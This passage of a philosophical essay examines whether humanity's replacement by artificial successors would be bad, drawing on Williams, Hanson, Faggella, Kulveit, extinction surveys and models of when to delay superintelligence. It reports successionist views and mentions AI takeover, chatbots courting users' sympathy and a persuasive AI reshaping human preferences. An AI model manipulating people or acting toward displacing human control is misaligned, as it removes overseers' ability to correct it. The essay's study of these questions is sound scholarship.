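Pugh and colleagues suspect that Cohen's view appeals to people largely because of history. If Michelangelo finished *Eve* and immediately wanted to destroy it for something better, few people would mind as much as they would mind losing *David*, which people have admired for centuries. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) explains the bias by people's attachments, since it hurts to lose things that have become part of our lives. This makes the bias easier to understand, but if a later generation felt no attachment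 to humanity and chose to end it, Quigley's reason for preserving humanity might no longer apply.

### Taking the human side

Shiller compares preferring one's own species to preferring one's own race or sex. Bernard Williams, on whom Finneron-Burns draws, rejected that comparison in "The Human Prejudice", an essay Grau (2016) defends in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams argued that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Humans matter to us, and they don't need to matter in any grander way. A critic who says that rationality or self-awareness is what really counts is no better off, because those things also matter only because they matter to us.

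This does not weaken Shiller's argument much, because he does not appeal to the universe. He starts from love, joy and insight, which his readers already value, and argues that artificial beings could have more of them. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, adds that people who value culture also value it in animals that have it. Valuing culture is therefore not just a disguised preference for humans.

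Williams makes a stronger case with his best-known example. Visitors from space who are wiser and better than we are conclude that they would improve the universe by removing our prejudices, or by removing us. Williams suspected that people who valued only rationality or moral capacity would collaborate with the visitors. Others could resist out of loyalty to their species, as a people might defend its culture against a more powerful group that wanted to absorb it.

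In the version that Williams thought difficult, the aliens kill nobody and painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. If loyalty justifies resisting even that, it can justify preserving humanity and not merely protecting people from murder. But loyalty to humanity is a reason only for humans. An artificial person could be just as loyal to its own kind, so loyalty cannot settle whether humans or artificial people should have the planet. Williams also knew how often people have lied and used violence in the name of group loyalty.

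This loyalty might not exclude artificial people anyway. Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's critics, asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. He thinks we would hardly care, and concludes that species membership is morally unimportant. Grau replies that the relevant idea of humanity is the everyday one rather than the biological one, and that both halves would count as human in the everyday sense. That seems right, but it means loyalty to humanity might one day extend to artificial people who had grown up in our families and towns, though not to strangers whom engineers had designed to be better than us.

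Nina Panickssery opposes AI succession because she prefers her own kind, though she concedes that it would be hard to justify a theory of value in which biological bodies were essential. She would never agree to kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels much the same about humanity.

Hardly anyone would agree to that, but killing and sterilising people is wrong whoever they are. Suppose instead that a woman's adult children freely decide to raise artificial children. She may be heartbroken that she will have no human grandchildren, and it would be cruel to tell her to be pleased because the artificial ones will be happier. Still, she has no right to stop her children. Family feeling gives people a good reason to want humanity to continue and to have human children, but it doesn't show that a world without humans would be worse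 for anyone who lacks that feeling. Panickssery seems to accept this, since she would not expect other people to prefer her family to their own. She relies on the fact that most people share her preference for the human species.

She would accept very gradual change if each generation grew out of the last and approved of the next. She contrasts the evolution of chimpanzees into humans with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. Someone could object that evolution also gave us an urge to hurt our enemies, which we try to resist. But most people who think about it are glad to love their families, and very few are glad to be vengeful.

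In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a huge alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. If we found a trick that would defeat them, Alexander thinks nearly everyone would want to use it. He doubts that this makes us bigots, any more than Native Americans would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

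He says this is because the aliens would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't use force. His example is therefore an argument against killing and conquest rather than for keeping humanity. Suppose instead that the aliens are peaceful and good company, and that over three hundred years people lose interest in having children. The aliens have violated nobody's rights, so anyone who still thinks this a catastrophe needs a reason like those Cohen, Williams and Panickssery offer. Alexander himself feels some resistance even to successors that have every quality he asks for.

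### Descendants always change

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, calls future AIs our descendants and thinks it is a mistake to see them as an alien fleet. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, including culture as well as DNA. Developers want AIs that can live among us, so they are giving them our laughter, love, friendship, art and music, as well as our markets and laws. Hanson expects those AIs to pass these on to the AIs they build.

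Hanson insists in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means this literally. Even a pebble that someone kicks into other pebbles produces descendants in his sense, though not very valuable ones, because they soon stop moving. A novel that influences other novelists produces more valuable descendants. Advanced AIs would be more valuable still, because they would inherit much more of us and could keep reproducing for a very long time.

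Readers replied that defining AIs as our descendants doesn't give anyone a reason to care about them. Someone could agree that AIs are descendants in Hanson's sense and still feel nothing for them. Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which favours creatures that favour their descendants, but the fact that selection favours something is no reason to want it.

Hanson's better argument, which Barnett also uses, is that our human descendants won't share our values either. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases conversations in which Hanson lists things about us that would upset many people from the ancient world. We have abandoned their gods, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance than about duty to family. He thinks it is neither feasible nor fair for one generation to set the values of all later ones.

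In one conversation, Hanson asks the researcher Katja Grace what she wants to preserve. She might not mind losing one song if people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop if they still liked music. Perhaps she could even give up music if people enjoyed "something like music" that was complex and difficult and let them show skill. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve whatever they actually value. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, tells Hanson that he would mostly be content with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He trusts how biological humans have adapted in the past but does not extend that trust to AI.

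Hanson's question is hard for writers who focus on culture, because they have to say how strange an artificial being's art could become before it no longer counted as the culture they wanted to save. It is much easier for writers who focus on survival, who can agree with Scheffler that people want humanity to continue even if its values change. Hanson concludes that we should be equally tolerant of machines whose values differ from ours. But people's tolerance of changed values in future humans could show that they care more about who their descendants are than about what those descendants value.

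*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* presents part of the disagreement as factual. People who worry about AI think it is more likely than future humans to murder everyone or to pursue goals worth almost nothing, and Hanson denies both. Shiller's example assumes that Hanson is right on both points, which leaves only the question of attachment.

### Who wants humanity to step aside

Hanson took the phrase "mind children" from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that future machines alarmed him less than they alarmed others because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also compares AIs to children, saying that we guide and teach our children without controlling them like machines, and that AI will be no different. The comparison overlooks that although children inherit the world because their parents die, their parents' generation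 doesn't have to be the last humans.

Others have called it prejudice to prefer humans, or have appealed to cosmic destiny. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement called effective accelerationism in 2022, and has written that it has no particular loyalty to biology. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes him as having faith in a drive within the universe towards more intelligent systems and wanting to speed it up. Williams's complaint applies much better to Verdon than to Shiller, because even if the universe did tend to produce intelligence, that would be no reason to speed that up.

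In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. A Vox reporter met attendees from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with Faggella and said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Some other attendees hoped to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them.

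Faggella argues that the "flame of consciousness" may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that an AI might carry it much further than humanity, which carries it now. A researcher from a major AI company went further, saying over drinks that he could accept the end of humanity because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Faggella at least wants somebody to be conscious, but the researcher's view is a very thin version of the culture-focused account, since a library also contains human text.

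Alexander's essay sets out what he would look for in a successor, so we can compare his conditions with Faggella's.

| Question | Alexander | Faggella, as Vox reports him |
|---|---|---|
| Must the successor be conscious? | Yes; losing consciousness for ever might be a total loss | Yes; spreading consciousness is the point |
| Must it consist of distinct individuals? | He would be more willing to accept it if it did | No such condition |
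| Must it have art, science and philosophy? | He hopes so, and adds curiosity | Not mentioned; he expects kinds of value we cannot imagine |
| Must it have music? | He hopes so, but fears it may not | Not mentioned |
| Must it have humour? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Must it have friendship? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Must it do more good than humans could? | No such condition | Yes, far more |
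| Must it take over without force? | He would be most willing to accept it if it did | No such condition |

Alexander worries about music because he thinks it may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, so an AI built for some other purpose might lack it. His condition about individuals also makes friendship possible, since a single mind spread over a galaxy would have nobody to befriend. But a successor could meet every condition in the table without ever laughing. Shiller and Hanson include more of what most people would miss. Shiller imagines good-humoured, loyal beings who form relationships, and Hanson's list of what AIs will inherit includes laughter and friendship.

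Elsewhere, Faggella calls what ultimately matters "potentia". One sympathetic reader takes this to mean life becoming more complex in a way that still respects individual humans. A critic thinks Faggella needed a new word because maximising something familiar, such as complexity, leads to absurd results. Random noise, for example, is extremely complex. Until Faggella defines "potentia" more precisely, it is hard to know whether a successor with a great deal of it would be good company, or even recognisably good. Alexander is more cautious, and doubts that AIs he would be comfortable with will appear by default.

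### Why such ideas might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests why the movement appeals to people. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it might end humanity, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, and they have grown up believing that technology makes life better. Kulveit argues that these tensions are uncomfortable, so ideas that relieve them tend to spread whether or not they are true. Believing that AI is our rightful heir lets the people building it see themselves as heroes and expect a good future.

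He thinks people build such ideologies from ideas already in circulation. Some of these ideas belittle humanity, some compare AIs to children or victims of discrimination, and others present the outcome as inevitable. AI systems may contribute too, because a chatbot that convinces users it deserves moral concern is likely to get more of their time and money.

Kulveit believes that these ideologies are false and dangerous, but he acknowledges that his explanation doesn't address whether they are true. It could not refute them, because people can adopt a correct view for the comfort it gives them. The wish for humanity to survive has an even simpler explanation, which is that evolution favoured people who cared about their offspring. One reader complained that Kulveit was analysing his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay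 about people who worry about AI safety. The explanation can still give AI developers a reason to recheck their reasoning if they find the case for replacement surprisingly comforting.

Kulveit argues in an appendix that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and that it would be better to let those wiser humans decide whether to replace humanity. He also argues that we understand consciousness and value so poorly that replacing humanity might destroy things we don't yet know how to describe. Like Christiano, he worries that AIs may become good at winning our sympathy, perhaps long before they become good at ethics. These objections are reasons to wait, and someone who accepted Shiller's argument in principle could agree with all of them.

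Kulveit also accuses advocates of arguing that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then treating this as support for the much bolder claim that whatever succession we are likely to get will be good. Shiller's argument supports only the more modest claim, because it applies to conscious beings who have much better lives than ours and to whom people have freely given way. A company that built the most powerful AI it could, and hoped it would be such a being, could not use his argument as a defence.

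## What people judge when asked about extinction and replacement

Philosophers who write about extinction often guess at what other people would think. Scheffler expected few people to be indifferent to a disaster after their own deaths, and Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would see little point in the survival of one last couple. Psychologists have tested some guesses like these, mostly about extinction and hardly any about replacement.

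### How much worse it is if everyone dies

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. For their main experiments they adapted Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most put them in that order, and then had to say which difference in badness was greater, between nobody and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. Parfit had used 99%, but they chose 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

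Each participant saw one of five versions of the question. The second version replaced people with zebras. The third replaced death with sterility, so that 80% or 100% of people could no longer have children. The fourth added a reminder that humanity could still have a long future after any catastrophe that left survivors. In the fifth, unless everyone died, humanity lived on for a very long time, without war, crime or sadness, in a future "better than today in every conceivable way".

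The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
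| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The question in the first row cannot separate people who hold an equivalence view from people who hold a fairly strong further-loss view, so the answers don't show that most people see no loss in extinction beyond the deaths. Suppose the deaths of everyone alive count as 100, and the loss of humanity's future adds *E*. Going from nobody to 80% dying is a loss of 80, and going from 80% to everyone is a loss of 20 + *E*, so the second difference is greater only if *E* is more than 60. Someone who thinks losing the future is as bad as four billion deaths has an *E* of about 50, and will still choose the first difference. With Parfit's 99%, *E* would have to be more than 98, so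 even fewer people might have agreed with him.

Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences until someone mentions them. The zebra version fits this explanation, since most people feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying person. It is also relevant to the survival-focused account, because many participants thought losing the last 20% of zebras was worse than losing the first 80%, even though zebras have no music or art. People can evidently want a species to survive for reasons other than preserving a culture, although some participants may simply enjoy seeing zebras.

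The sterility version is the closest to a last human generation with nothing after it. It made a clear difference in Britain, but in America the gap between 29% and 19% narrowly missed statistical significance. Nobody dies in this version, but it still does individuals great harm, because four times as many people lose the chance to have children in the first step as in the second.

Describing a very good future had the largest effect. In both countries it added about 27 percentage points to the effect of the reminder alone, and Schubert and colleagues infer that people care how good the future would be. But they also told participants in this version, and in no other, that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Some people may have reacted to the loss of culture and not to the loss of happiness.

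The first survey gives some separate support for their reading, because people who expected a better future also thought extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). The same people were lukewarm about the idea that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. They seem to have wanted the future to be good, but not to have cared much about filling it with as many people as possible.

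### Bad, but sixth on the list

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simplest question with samples of 143 to 251 people, asking whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The added "neither" option may explain why the share answering "bad" was lower than the earlier 78%. The study did not repeat the comparison of three outcomes.

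Participants in one of the American samples also rated a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. They most strongly endorsed the reasons that it would destroy all human progress, that it would break a duty to protect future generations, and that it would hurt the people who died. The first sounds like a concern for culture, but most participants were imagining a disaster that killed everyone, so they did not have to say whether they would mind if somebody else carried the progress on.

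In the same sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When Coleman and colleagues asked another sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transport. To try to change people's minds, they first asked some participants how likely the death of a whole city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold participants then gave for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they wanted to divide resources between extinction and other problems. Agreement that preventing extinction should come first is therefore a poor guide to what people would give up to prevent it.

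### Would people accept AI successors?

There seems to be no survey of whether the public, AI researchers or philosophers would accept a good AI successor, but pollsters have asked about related matters. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 69% of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. People who want to ban sentient AI presumably would not want to leave it the planet, but their reason might be fear rather than attachment to the human species. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. Those people might be less worried about a peaceful successor.

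Many people also doubt that an artificial being could have the qualities a good successor would need. In a 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 83% of Americans agreed with a statement that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. The statement was adapted from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, but the poll did not name its source. Specialists are more open to the possibility of artificial minds. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in fields including AI, philosophy and forecasting, who thought it very probable that a computer could in principle have experiences.

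The only figures on how many people who work in AI would accept human extinction are guesses. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, thinks roughly 10% of them would accept it because they expect AI to be morally better than we are, and roughly 5% because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay against utilitarian influence at AI companies, cites both numbers. It also describes an xAI employee who posted such opinions and later announced that he no longer worked there. If others keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, even an anonymous survey might undercount them.

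### An experiment that would separate survival from culture

Schubert and colleagues' sterility version would be a good starting point, because in it humanity ends without anybody being killed. Researchers could describe four futures with the same number of conscious people, all equally happy. Either humans live on, or they die out peacefully and artificial people succeed them. In each case, the people who live on either have music, humour, friendship and art or have lost interest in them and enjoy other things. Suppose participants gave these average ratings out of 100:

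| Who lives on | With music, humour, friendship and art | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90 | 60 |
| Artificial people | 50 | 30 |

In this invented example, futures with humans score 40 points higher than futures with artificial people if both have culture, and 30 points higher if neither does. Culture adds 30 points to a human future and 20 to an artificial one. On a strict culture-focused account, culture should add the same amount to both, and the top and bottom rows should be the same. On a strict survival-focused account, culture should add nothing to the artificial futures, because music matters only as part of human lives. Someone who cares only about how happy people are should rate all four futures the same. The most telling comparison is between humans without culture, who scored 60 here, and artificial people with it, who scored 50.

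A fifth future, in which unconscious machines made the music, would test whether experience matters. Other versions could make the successors kind or cruel, or have them grow up in human families. The researchers would also have to ask participants afterwards whether they believed the description. If most of them cannot imagine a machine that knows what friendship means, they will reject the artificial people for lacking an understanding the researchers told them to assume.

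### How many lives Shakespeare is worth

Another way to compare people with culture is to make someone choose between them. In Gulf News' *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May asks how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to save Shakespeare's works from destruction. He answers that one innocent life would be too many. He also imagines that a terrorist has planted a bomb in the Louvre and rescuers can save either several people or the art. He doubts that many of us would seriously consider saving the art.

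He is probably right about both cases, but they are a poor measure of value. Most people would also refuse to kill one innocent person to save five others, because they think nobody may use a person that way, not because they value one life above five. The Louvre case avoids this problem, since the rescuers kill nobody. But only the trapped visitor has a claim to be rescued, so someone can save the visitor over the *Mona Lisa* without comparing their value. People do accept some danger for art. In 2019 firefighters went into the burning Notre-Dame cathedral to save the building and its treasures, and few people thought it absurd to risk lives for them.

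We also can't safely generalize from one painting to all art. If the Louvre burned down, people would still have the Prado and could paint new pictures. Losing all art and the ability to make more would be a different kind of loss. Nor can we safely generalize from one visitor's death to human extinction, because her death is terrible for her and her family, but humanity goes on.

May's choice becomes easy again when everyone and everything is at stake. If the options are to save all the people or all the existing art, even a writer focused on culture should save the people, because they will make more art. The accounts give different answers only when someone else could take over the art, a situation that a rescuer in the Louvre never faces.

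May uses Shakespeare to address a different question. He argues that if art is worth so few human lives, it can hardly justify the enormous suffering that humans cause to animals. He concludes that human extinction might make the world better and still be a tragedy, because the good of art and science, and of experiencing them, would be lost. He adds that existing people would lose much by dying, but people who are never born lose nothing. By his own reasoning, we can learn little about a choice between culture and future generations from a choice between paintings and museum visitors.

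### Protector or successor

People who argue in public about AI risk seldom say what they think would be lost. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used three language models to analyse 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, many with prominent AI researchers and executives. The models broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones. On extinction, the researchers paired each of 26 optimistic arguments with each of 43 pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest premise on which the two conflicted. That premise was a claim about causes in 37% of the disagreements, a forecast in 27%, and a moral claim in only 1.2%, although moral claims made up about 15% of the premises.

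A later version of the analysis, which covers many more pairs, lists the main questions in dispute. One is whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor, with 20 optimistic arguments and 16 pessimistic ones. The most common optimistic argument, made by five speakers, was that AI would solve threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument, made by six, was that AI would make humans obsolete and become the dominant species.

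Four speakers on the optimistic side said that machines could carry life from Earth and the human legacy into space even if biological humans died. Two on the pessimistic side said that machines would outlast humans, who are too fragile to survive for long on a cosmic scale. These six speakers seem to disagree mainly about whether it would be good for machines to outlast us. Two other pessimists argued that a world without consciousness would have no value, which is close to the welfare-focused account.

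Such a conflict might rarely appear as the root of a disagreement for several reasons. Speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them, and a model may supply one as vague as "humanity being destroyed is bad". Two people can both accept that premise but mean different things by "humanity". The models might then record a conflict over definitions, which they found at the root of 17% of the disagreements. And if two speakers disagree first about whether AI can be controlled, any later disagreement about values doesn't count as the root. Truong and colleagues are probably right that most of these speakers differ mainly about what AI will do, but the speakers might still disagree about a successor if they all expected one.

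### What such judgments are evidence of

Surveys can show that philosophers are wrong about what nearly everyone thinks. Roughly a third of Coleman and colleagues' participants did not say that human extinction would be bad, which is more than most writing on the subject would suggest. But majorities can be wrong about what is valuable, as they have been about slavery, so Shiller would not be refuted if most people polled favoured the human species.

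It is reasonable to trust people's answers more when they have thought about the relevant facts, and humanity's possible future is clearly relevant to how bad extinction would be. This is a reason to give answers to the long-term version more weight than answers to the plain one. However, a reminder printed just above a question may also lead people to guess which answer the researchers want.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more, since participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to hold that view. But doing well on such a test does not make someone good at ethics, and some philosophers who have thought about extinction for years still hold equivalence views. The 86% figure among people focused on existential risk is not conclusive either, because anyone who already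 found extinction uniquely bad had a good reason to take up that cause.

People's judgments about replacement would matter even if they were wrong about what is valuable. If a survey found that most people could not bear the thought of artificial heirs, even kind or musical ones, that would be evidence against Shiller's premise that humanity could die out in relative comfort.

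## What each account changes in debates about AI

Public arguments about AI mostly concern what it will do, but some practical choices also depend on what is worth preserving. For example, a government deciding whether to delay a powerful system needs some idea of how bad a machine takeover would be.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how 29 directions for technical research might each lower the risk of human extinction. They focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Computer scientists can have a more focused discussion if they agree on the outcome they want to avoid, and nearly everyone agrees that the survival of the species matters.

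It makes sense for a research agenda to focus on stopping AI from killing everyone, because people who hold any of the three accounts can join that project without agreeing on what a good future contains. A project that aimed at a good future would first have to define one.

A species can survive in a terrible condition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, lists the risk that whoever controls a superintelligence will use it to seize power. A dictator who ruled ten billion frightened people forever would not have made humanity extinct, and neither would a virus that took away everyone's ability to reason or the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Critch and Krueger discuss economic displacement and human enfeeblement, but as conditions that could make extinction more likely.

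Suppose a government can pay either for a shelter where ten thousand people could outlast any war between AI systems, or for safeguards against a permanent dictatorship. If only the existence of the species counts, the shelter may be the better choice. People who hold the survival-focused account might still choose the safeguards, because they want humans to live good lives, not just to survive.

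Counting every human extinction as a catastrophe also settles the case of artificial heirs in advance. By that measure, people freely having fewer children and leaving the Earth to happy artificial people would be as complete a failure as a massacre. This matters little while nobody knows how to build such heirs, but it would matter a great deal if somebody did, because the agreement that Critch and Krueger rely on would then break down.

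### Whether to wait

Developers could delay a superintelligence to make it safer. Let a good human-led future be worth 1, and let a future that AI runs without humans be worth *v*. The chance of an AI takeover is *p* if developers launch the system now and *q* if they wait, and waiting has a cost *c*. The expected value of launching now is (1 − *p*) + *pv*, and the expected value of waiting is (1 − *q*) + *qv* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that waiting is better when

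(*p* − *q*)(1 − *v*) > *c*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.02.

| Value of the AI's future (*v*) | Launch now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (mostly suffering) | 0.70 | 0.83 | Wait |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Equal |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.975 | Launch now |

With these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if *v* is below 0.8. Someone who holds the survival-focused account will put *v* near 0 no matter how happy the machines are. On the culture-focused account, *v* depends on whether the machines make and enjoy music, jokes and art. Someone who counts only welfare might put *v* close to 1 if they share Barnett's optimism about machine minds, at 0 if they think the machines would feel nothing, or below 0 if they expect the machines to suffer.

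The accounts also affect *c*. Ten years is a large part of a human life but a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years. A welfare-focused writer who cares about that whole future might put *c* at 0.0001, and waiting would then be worthwhile for any *v* below 0.999. So even someone who thinks an AI civilisation would be almost as good as a human one may have reason to wait.

Waiting to launch superintelligence is also risky, because something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom mentions a simple model by Binder in which waiting is best while safety work improves the odds of success faster than other dangers accumulate. Suppose the chance of a successful launch is 80% this year and would be 81% next year, a proportional gain of 1.25%. If the yearly risk of some other catastrophe is 0.5%, it is worth waiting.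 Once another year would raise the chance only from 95% to 95.3%, a proportional gain of about 0.3%, it is no longer worth waiting.

### The people who would die in the meantime

In his own paper, Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

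In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone has the yearly risk of death of a healthy young adult, roughly 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

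This result depends on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. With the same 20 added years, the limit would also vary with age. A child who expects to live another 75 years would gain from the launch only if the risk were below 21%, while an 80-year-old with nine years left would gain at any risk up to 69%.

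Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. The best delay in this version is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Very fast progress favours an earlier launch because the system is soon safe enough, and so does very slow progress, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. For many of the parameter values he tries, it is best to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

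Concern for living people can also favour delaying superintelligence. If a takeover would kill all eight billion of them, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% saves 800 million lives in expectation. At 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 13 years. A five-year delay that reduced the risk this much would therefore save more people than would die during it, even if superintelligence could have prevented every death from the day it was launched.

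The model counts only the lives of people now alive and leaves out any other value in humanity's future. Suppose someone thinks that other value equals another 10,000 years of life for each living person, and is sure that humanity would survive without superintelligence. They should launch only if (1 − *x*) × 11,400 is greater than 10,040, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction, *x*, falls from 97% to about 12%. The 10,000 figure is invented, but the example shows how much the result depends on treating extinction as no worse than the deaths it involves.

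Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the perspective that includes future generations, along with questions about digital minds. One reader predicted in the comments that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people was not the view he would endorse all things considered, but might be one component of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

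How much a delay improves safety also depends on who else waits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders who doubt that they can safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other outsiders to impose restraint. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) mentions an essay on pacing AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay sets out what legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Such steps add little safety if rivals continue at full speed, because one of them could then build a dangerous system almost as soon as Anthropic would have.

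### What to align AI to

Delay is useful only if developers spend the time making AI do something better, and they disagree about what that would be. One possible aim is for AI to serve human preferences. Most people enjoy music and friendship and want humanity to survive, so such an AI would normally protect all three. But it would protect them only as long as people wanted them, and a persuasive AI might change what people wanted.

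Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, propose starting from what humans need to exist. Their five values are survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They think these values can make vaguer instructions more specific. For example, an AI told to be harmless would avoid threatening any of the five. They give survival priority, writing that "survival must precede flourishing".

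People must survive to flourish, but it doesn't follow that survival always comes first. People drive across the country to see their friends even though staying home would be safer. An AI that gave survival strict priority might forbid the trip, or at least forbid taking even a tiny risk with the survival of the species to make everyone's life much better.

Hou and Green also argue that it would be absurd to value human extinction, because no humans would then be left to value anything. This assumes that only humans can value things, which someone who expects conscious AI will deny. A person can also sensibly want an outcome that will leave them unable to want anything, as a soldier does when he chooses to die for his country.

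Hou and Green's scheme includes culture mainly because people need it to survive. Humans have few detailed instincts, so each generation has to teach the next how to live. This is a better reason to teach farming and medicine than to teach the violin, although Hou and Green say the five values can also support flourishing if people interpret them more generously.

Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmopolitan values suggest a third target, which would include the flourishing of very different minds. In cases like these, an AI would behave differently depending on which of the three targets it pursued.

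| Situation | AI aligned to human preferences | AI aligned to human survival | AI aligned to cosmopolitan value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone freely decides not to have children | Makes the last generation comfortable | Tries to change their minds, or raises children itself | Asks who would live well afterwards |
| People give up art for pleasures they like more | Supplies the pleasures | Does not object if they still raise and teach children | May object, if a good life needs more than pleasure |
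| Conscious machines need land that people want for golf | Builds the golf course | Has no reason to object to either use | Weighs the interests of both |

An AI aligned to survival behaves worst in the first case, where it might override people's most personal decisions. The third case is a problem for an AI aligned to human preferences, which would ignore the machines' interests unless people cared about them.

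Some people would let the AI itself choose what to aim for. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Scott Alexander as writing that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was benevolent. Even if they could, it might not keep humans or human music. If it concluded that happier beings should have the planet, people would already have given up the power to refuse.

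AI companies have written more about who should stay in control than about what the distant future should contain. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Ball (2026) asks in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on OpenAI's website, how a free society should change to preserve individual rights and agency, though he says such posts give their authors' views, not the company's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes powerful AI as a rite of passage that will test humanity, and hopes civilisation will come through it and use AI to improve everyone's quality of life.

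Human oversight is compatible with all three targets, because people could use their control to pursue any of them. It keeps the choice open, which Christiano thought a strong reason to prefer aligned AI even to a promising successor. But it also leaves the choice to whoever oversees the AI, and a company might choose a very different future from a parliament.

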